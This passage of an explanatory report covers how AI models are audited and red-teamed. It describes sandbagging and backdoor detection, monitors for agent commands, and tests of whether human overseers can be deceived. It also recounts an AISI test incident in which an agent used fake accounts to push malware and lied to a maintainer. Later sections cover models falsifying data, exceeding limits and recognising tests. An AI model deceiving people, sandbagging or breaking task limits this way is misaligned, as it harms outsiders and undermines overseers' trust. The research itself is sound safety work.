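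The auditors, also three or four people, had the models' files and a weaker model that they knew to be honest. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. They judged one of the five models correctly, identifying one of the two sandbaggers but missing the other and wrongly accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging.

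In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, and this exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger.

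With one team of auditors and so few models, the exercise can't give a reliable detection rate. The red team was also trying hard to win, as a malicious developer would, so an accidental flaw might be easier to find. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the auditors' basic methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger then too.

Automated auditors allow many more trials. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten possible behaviours after each attempt. With ordinary chat, the list included the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target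 to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 per cent.

Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than this, so access to a model's files doesn't help much unless the auditor can interpret them. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. Every model in the set had something hidden in it, so the figures don't measure false accusations, which were the human auditors' main problem.

The way someone plants a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had the most success finding planted behaviours in models trained on documents that described the behaviour, and much less in models trained on conversations that demonstrated it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose produced much stronger backdoors than sample conversations. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a strong backdoor and one that is hard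 to find, although the two studies planted very different behaviours.

### What outsiders can test without the training data

Outside teams rarely see a developer's training data, and the people who published a poisoned model may have deleted it. Several tests don't need it:

| What the team has | What it can do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Poison a copy of the documents it retrieves; try likely triggers; watch its actions | Whether some untried trigger works |
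| The model's files | Scan for traces of poison; try thousands of short triggers | Complex triggers and varied responses |
| The original model and the fine-tuning recipe | Train a clean copy and compare the two | Poison already in the original |
| Public web data and an open training recipe | Poison a small model; trace planted text through public filters | What is in the developer's own data |

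Microsoft's scanner is for teams that have the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text from there, using 510 different settings. The model often reproduces some of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring phrases and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger produces signs such as the model largely ignoring the rest of the prompt and giving much less varied output. An approximate trigger is often enough, because part of the phrase can set off the same behaviour.

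The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have about a 25 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that backdoors that produce varied responses, such as insecure code, are harder to detect, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

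Triggers that aren't fixed phrases may be even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it.

A team can also try candidate triggers one after another. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tested roughly 24,000 tokens on a selection of them. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the list of tokens themselves. A team could test every possible one-token trigger this way, but not every possible phrase. Some models also misbehaved after so many random tokens that the real trigger didn't stand out, though misbehaving that easily is itself suspicious.

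A backdoor sometimes activates without its trigger. When Pallakonda and colleagues made one of their smaller agents choose its words more randomly than usual, it tried to steal credentials in about 1.3 per cent of requests that lacked the trigger. At that rate, about 360 independent requests would give a tester a 99 per cent chance of eliciting at least one attempt. The tester would have to check the agent's commands to notice it, because the agent's replies wouldn't mention the theft.

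Anyone who runs an agent can check its commands, even without the model's files. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor screens each command with a small, fast program and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation to check whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands. But every theft used the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other attacks.

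Removing a backdoor is less dependable than blocking its effects. Hughes and colleagues got mixed results from pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor is in them. Deleting half of one type of component cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21 to 10 per cent, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made a model's tone hostile were harder to remove. After the researchers deleted 90 per cent of the model, it scored no better than guessing on the knowledge test, but the trigger worked more often than before. A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model would usually do better to replace the model than repair it.

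## How do testers check whether human overseers can be deceived?

A fraudster or the AI assistant might deceive the employee who approves the company's outgoing emails. The fraudster could use prompt injection, or phone her and pretend to be a manager who needs an email approved at once. The assistant could report that it has checked a supplier's account number when it hasn't.

These two threats need different tests. A fraudster will certainly try to deceive the overseer, so testers play the fraudster and count how often they succeed. With a model, testers also have to find out how often it tries to deceive the overseer. If the assistant falsely describes one email in 500, and the employee approves 30 per cent of those, about six falsely described emails in every 10,000 go out. Most studies measure only one of these rates.

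### Simulated phishing and pretext calls

In simulated phishing, testers send employees a harmless fake email, such as a delivery notice. They record who clicks the link, who then types in a password, and who reports the email. A pretext call is a similar test by telephone. The tester might ring the help desk under a false name and ask for a new password, to see whether staff check the caller's identity first.

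*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes simulated phishing emails whose links led to a web page that tried to get the employee to do something unsafe, such as submit a password. Clicking the link is a less serious failure than submitting a password, and a company that counts clicks will report a higher failure rate than one that counts submitted passwords, even if their staff behave identically.

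The click rate also depends on the email. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten simulated campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a link to update a password, but about 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. A company could therefore appear to improve from one month to the next just by sending a less tempting email.

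*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long study designed to limit such problems. The researchers sent more than 13,000 emails, starting before any mandatory training so that they had a baseline. They divided employees at random into 30 groups, partly to make colleagues less likely to warn each other, and nobody received the same email twice.

How often people report an attack matters as much as how often they fall for it. Suppose 100 employees receive the same phishing email, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of giving away a password and a 5 per cent chance of reporting the email. The chance that at least one password leaks is 95 per cent, but the chance that somebody reports the attack is 99 per cent. Whether the company is harmed then depends largely on how soon the report arrives and what the security team does with it. When only one employee approves the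 assistant's emails, she has no colleagues to make up for her mistake.

The evidence that these exercises make staff more careful is weak. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees who failed a test to different kinds of training or to none. On average, trained employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. *A Serious Game for Simulating Cyberattacks to Teach Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that in an earlier experiment with more than 14,000 employees, simulated phishing combined with voluntary training made people more likely to fall for phishing.

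*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of one company's staff, offers a partial explanation. Phishing training helped because it periodically reminded employees that phishing exists. They rarely read the training material, because they lacked time or didn't think it useful. The researchers concluded that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge. If the same is true of people who approve an AI assistant's actions, giving them fewer requests to approve would help more than a course on deceptive AI.

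### Experiments on persuasion

To measure how well a model persuades people, researchers need a comparison group, since people sometimes change their minds on their own. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a proposition online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, human and AI, received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

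When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a human without them (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent). This means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64 per cent of the time when the two differed. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a person. An assistant with access to the company's email would know far more about the employee than her age and politics.

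A debate about public policy has no correct answer, though, and the participants lost nothing by changing their minds. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is closer to an overseer's job and involved 1,242 people. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some had no persuader, while others had one who argued for a particular answer, either a person paid to succeed or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

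Quiz takers were about 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the answer Claude argued for than the one a human persuader argued for. When Claude argued for wrong answers, their accuracy was about 15 points lower than that of people who took the quiz alone. But the quiz takers could not look anything up, whereas an employee who doubts an account number can phone the supplier. Both experiments also used models that are now old, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

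### Manipulation tests in safety frameworks

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of these abilities. In one of the company's tests, people compared a model's arguments with replies from users of a Reddit debating forum. In another, the model played a con artist and tried to get money from a second model.

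Testing deception on a model instead of a person is cheap and harms nobody, but it measures how easily that model is deceived, which may be quite different from how easily a person is. A red team could use models to find deceptions that seem likely to work, then try a few of them on volunteers.

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks its framework tracks and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and other measures. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Its definition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model that falls well short of this definition could still persuade a tired employee to approve an email.

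### Do reviewers accept convincing mistakes?

An overseer can also approve bad work because it looks good, even if nobody is trying to persuade her. Developers often train models on human ratings, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model can then earn a better rating by being right or by seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these happens.

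Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about a long text, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. The training did not make the model better at these tasks, but it made participants more likely to accept wrong work. The share of wrong work they accepted was 24 percentage points higher after the training for the questions and 18 points higher for the programs. Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Participants might have caught more mistakes with more time, but many real overseers are also short of time.

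A company can run a similar test on its own approval process. Testers would mix harmful emails with ordinary ones and ask employees to approve or reject each. Half the employees, chosen at random, would see accurate summaries of the harmful emails, and the other half would see misleading ones. If the first group approves 10 per cent of the harmful emails and the second group 30 per cent, the misleading summaries account for the extra 20 percentage points. The testers should also count how many ordinary emails each group rejects, because an employee who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the harmful emails.

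The proportion of harmful emails matters too. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures for a particular object. They missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the pictures contained it, but 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did. If half the emails in a test were harmful, the employees would probably look more careful than they are in ordinary work, where almost every email is fine.

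### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive real people during an AISI test meant to measure hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to find a protected piece of data on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

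In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

That agent first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then looked for software that the target network might use. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent chose myNetwork, a free network-scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub. The program's developer had nothing to do with the test, but their email domain happened to appear in the simulated network's records.

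Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but its maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent opened an account under a false name, proposed a bug fix that contained hidden malware, and emailed the maintainer to press for approval. If the maintainer had accepted the fix, this would have been a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach its users.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the malware and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent denied the accusation and created a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to vouch for the code. The agent seems to have planned the deception, because a summary of its reasoning reproduced by Willison (2026) says it decided to time the second account's comment to look independent.

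Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then refused the change for security reasons. Demir had assumed he was arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

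### Why it happened

AISI attributes the agents' behaviour to several causes. The task was hard, and the agents pursued it persistently. Nobody had told them not to attack outsiders over the internet or deceive people, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider it as models became more capable.

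A mistake in the instructions made the task even harder. According to SC Media, some agents on the more difficult range received the prompt for the easier one. XenoSpectrum explains that this prompt put part of the network off limits, even though the intended solution went through it. In 7 of 10 such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part anyway. The mistake can't fully explain why agents broke the limits, since AISI found that they also did so in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

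Experts disagreed about how much to blame the model. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points to the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the behaviour may be hard to eliminate, because it has appeared in models from several developers who have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Both can be right, since AISI's choices made the attack possible, but most of the 122 runs took place under similar conditions without such behaviour.

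AISI cautions that it observed only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. It is also unsure whether the agent recognised that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

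After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. It resumed most of its paused evaluations around the start of October, after adding monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also promised to check that each task can be solved the intended way, and to design tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its limits.

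### An accident, not a measurement

The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is almost no evidence of how often people would be fooled. Even if nine in ten maintainers would have accepted the malicious code, there was a one in ten chance that this one would refuse. He also had Demir's warning, which most maintainers would not have had. And he was not overseeing the AI system. The agent's supervisors worked at AISI, and nobody had set out to test whether the agent could deceive them.

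Measuring the effect of a false endorsement would require many reviewers, chosen in advance, and a comparison group, which the incident lacked. Half of the reviewers might see a malicious change with a false endorsement from a second account, and the other half the same change without it. The difference in approvals would show how much the endorsement mattered.

The incident does show that a model can start deceiving strangers without instructions to do so. How often models try is a separate question, which AISI examined afterwards in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as in the real incident. The researchers counted how often a model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

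| Developer | Model | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These rates count only attempts, because software simulated everyone the agents dealt with and there was no real person to deceive. Some models also recognised the simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

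Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing them. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles for stopping, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse where attacking is easier.

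Another experiment is more directly relevant to overseers because Mythos 5's answers about an attack often didn't match its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and cause harm. But when the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they added a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

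An employee who asks the assistant whether an email is safe may therefore get a sensible answer that doesn't predict what it will do. Its reasoning may also mislead her. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, such as the presence of a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because such reasoning made its actions look justified. They acknowledge that their study relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves and covers only hacking challenges.

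### Consent, debriefing and harm

To test whether people can be deceived, testers usually have to deceive them, and someone who knows exactly what is coming will be more careful. The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no practical alternative would work. Psychologists may not deceive participants about anything likely to cause pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception as early as feasible and let participants withdraw their data.

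A red team is not necessarily bound by that code, but a company could adopt much of it. It could tell staff that it will test the approval process at unannounced times during the year, and set the limits of those tests in the rules of engagement. Such notice is weaker than a volunteer's consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse. The company could compensate by keeping individual results from managers and promising not to punish anyone who fails. Fear of punishment would also make staff less willing to report real mistakes.

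A simulated phishing email can do harm even if nobody clicks on it. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent employees one that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and later apologised. Avoiding such lures makes the test less realistic, since a real criminal might well use them. But the company can use an email about parking permits to learn whether staff check a sender's address, without making them think they have been given money.

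Debriefing people immediately can make the results less accurate. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees who fell for a simulated phishing email immediately saw a page explaining the campaign. This treats them fairly, but they can then warn colleagues who haven't yet received the email. Testers could wait a few days until everyone has taken part, as long as nobody is left worrying about a mistake in the meantime. A short conversation may work better than a web page, since *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found that staff rarely read training material.

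People outside the organisation can't consent through their employer. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether its maintainers would notice. They had not asked the maintainers, who objected to being used as test subjects. The next year Linux developers banned the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper. AISI had not planned such a test, but Demir and the maintainer were in much the same position and learned what had happened only afterwards. A planned test could recruit maintainers who agree to review some changes containing hidden flaws over several months. They would work on copies of their projects, so that no flaw approved by mistake reaches users.

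## What does a red team's result prove?

A red team that gets the company's assistant to email the salary list to a stranger, and can do it again, has proved that this failure is possible. Finding no failures proves only that these testers didn't find one with the time and access they had.

Red-teaming of this kind shows that a failure is possible, but even a repeatable failure doesn't show how common it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls such a result an "existence proof". For example, the attack plans that GAO obtained showed that four chatbots' safeguards could fail, but not how often they would fail for other people.

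A clean result can mislead readers who apply it beyond the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models worked on extremely hard hacking problems while a nearby server, which they were not supposed to attack, offered an easier way to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services. In a set of AISI's simulated hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

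### Twelve successes in 400 attempts

Suppose testers hide an instruction in a supplier's brochure and have the assistant summarise it 400 times. They find the salary list in the outgoing mail 12 times, a success rate of 3 per cent. Another 400 attempts would probably give a slightly different rate, so the testers should also report a range, such as the Wilson interval, a standard method that gives 1.7 to 5.2 per cent here. The interval includes every true rate p for which the observed 3 per cent is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/400). If many teams ran tests like this one, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

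A fraudster can send more than one brochure, so even a low success rate per attempt can give a high chance of success overall. If each try succeeds with probability p, n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 tries at 3 per cent, that is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives 29 and 65 per cent.

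The company then changes the assistant, and the testers repeat the exercise with no successes in 400 attempts. If the true rate were still 3 per cent, a clean run that long would happen about once in 200,000 times (0.97⁴⁰⁰), so the change almost certainly helped against this brochure, but it may not have brought the rate down to zero. To find an upper limit, the testers solve (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, where p is the rate at which a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so np must be about 3. This gives the "rule of three", which says that after n clean attempts, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/n.

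Here the limit is 3/400, or 0.75 per cent. An attacker with 20 tries could have a 14 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.9925²⁰). That is the worst case reasonably consistent with the test result, and the real chance may be much lower. To bring the worst case for 20 tries below 1 per cent, the testers would need about 6,000 attempts without a single success.

### Attackers who don't follow the formula

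These calculations assume that each try has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the others. An attacker who adapts breaks both assumptions. If the first brochure fails, the fraudster rewrites it, and his twentieth version may be far more likely to work. The limit of 0.75 per cent applies only to the brochure the testers used. A reworded one might work every time, just as adaptive attacks beat defences that had stopped nearly every fixed attack.

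The chance of success can also vary between situations. Suppose the 400 attempts before the fix consisted of 40 different requests from employees, each repeated ten times, and all 12 successes came from two of those requests. Twenty tries at a randomly chosen request would then succeed only about 5 per cent of the time, instead of 46 per cent. But a fraudster who found out which two requests worked would almost always succeed within 20 tries. The interval of 1.7 to 5.2 per cent would also be too narrow, because the test covered only 40 situations. Testers can guard against this by reporting results for each request separately.

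In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict what persistent attackers could achieve. They try each harmful request 100 times, estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, and use this variation to predict how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. In their formula, the share of requests that never succeed shrinks as a power of the number of tries. If 40 per cent of requests fail all 100 tries and the power is 0.4, then 40 × (100/1,000)⁰·⁴, or about 16 per cent, fail all 1,000.

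That power differs between attacks, so the attack that works best on the first try may not work best over many. When Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

Repetition can work without any skill at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small open models 313 harmful questions with no jailbreak. They first took each model's single most predictable answer, then 10,000 randomly varied ones:

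| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and with so many samples, even rare errors by the judge can inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, find a "harmful" answer to 63 per cent of questions that never received one. The true figures could therefore be lower, although the differences between models suggest that judge error doesn't explain all of the results.

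Ordinary rewording also had large effects. Phi-4 had roughly a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but Angell and colleagues estimated a 19 per cent chance for the most effective of 25 plain paraphrases. Even a precise rate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

### When can two success rates be compared?

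A rival vendor's assistant with an advertised attack success rate of 1 per cent isn't necessarily safer than the company's own, which had a rate of 3 per cent. Each rate depends on how many attempts the tester made, which prompts they used and who judged the results.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of how much the number of attempts matters. Researchers had reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, against 31 per cent for an older method. But they counted their own as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, and took only one answer per request from the older method. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment on the model Llama 2 7B, asking 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times each, without a jailbreak but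 with the model set to choose its words very randomly, got an 83 per cent success rate.

Testers can also make an attack's success rate look lower by requiring every attempt to succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this measure to find reliable attacks. If an attack works half the time, at least one of five tries succeeds 97 per cent of the time, but all five succeed only 3 per cent of the time.

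Some test prompts aren't harmful. The 160 questions in a widely cited comparison of jailbreaks included one about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of the ten questions meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, *Comparison requires valid measurement* counts one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed. A model that answers such questions gets a worse score without being any more dangerous.

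Judges can miss real successes and flag harmless answers. On average, the measured success rate is the true rate times the share of real successes that the judge catches, plus the share of attempts that fail times the judge's false alarm rate. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on two systems. On the first, the judge catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the other answers, for a measured rate of 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent, for a measured rate of 46 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both systems, but the second looks safer.

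False alarms matter even more when real successes are rare. If the true success rate were 3 per cent, a judge that caught 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of other answers would produce a measured rate of 4.6 per cent, and over 40 per cent of the successes it counted would be mistakes. The company's testers can avoid most of these errors by checking the outgoing mail. Testers who have to decide whether advice is dangerous have no such check, so they should measure the judge's errors separately for each system they compare.

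OpenAI reports one comparison that meets most of these conditions. Gray Swan ran the same 1,810 prompt injection attacks against two models and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The estimate was 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The attacks came from contests held earlier in the year, so the figures are good evidence that the newer model resists known attacks better, but weaker evidence about how it would handle new attacks designed for it. OpenAI also warns against comparing its latest safety scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

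### Forecasting rare failures

A few thousand attempts can't reveal much about failures that happen once in many millions of uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

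In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from near misses. A prompt that doesn't cause a failure in testing may still have a small chance of causing one, and that chance is much higher for some prompts than for others. They estimate this probability, p, for each test prompt and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

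For example, suppose the company tests 1,000 different brochures. One in 100 works at least 0.01 per cent of the time, and one in 1,000 works at least 1 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the probability halves when the brochure is ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, it will halve again with the next tenfold increase in rarity. The best brochure in 10,000 should work about 10 per cent of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 32 per cent, although the company has never seen one that good.

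When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. A forecast of 1 per cent could therefore mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, which is a wide range but still useful for deciding whether a clean test result is reassuring. However, the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. The researchers leave open how well the method would work if users started asking for different things.

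Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts that had been marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One reason a forecast can be too low is that users sometimes send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and extrapolating from common prompts cannot predict how a model will respond to it.

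They address this by training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version typically reduced it by a factor of about 3. The developer would presumably still need training data that includes the rare kinds of prompt, which are hard to collect for a danger nobody has thought of.

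Measuring the small probabilities also takes many sampled answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by deliberately making an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most outside teams don't have.

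### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. If it recognises the test and behaves better, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more attempts won't correct the error. A model can also behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. A failure may then show only what the model does when it believes its actions have no consequences.

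Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. But a model that can tell the difference when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working, and the study did not measure whether the models acted on what they recognised.

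Other evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage over three days, and OpenAI published the findings. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

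It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the more obviously dangerous tasks might also have looked more like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably expected to pour a liquid in the test, and went ahead even though it had noted that refusing might be the correct answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

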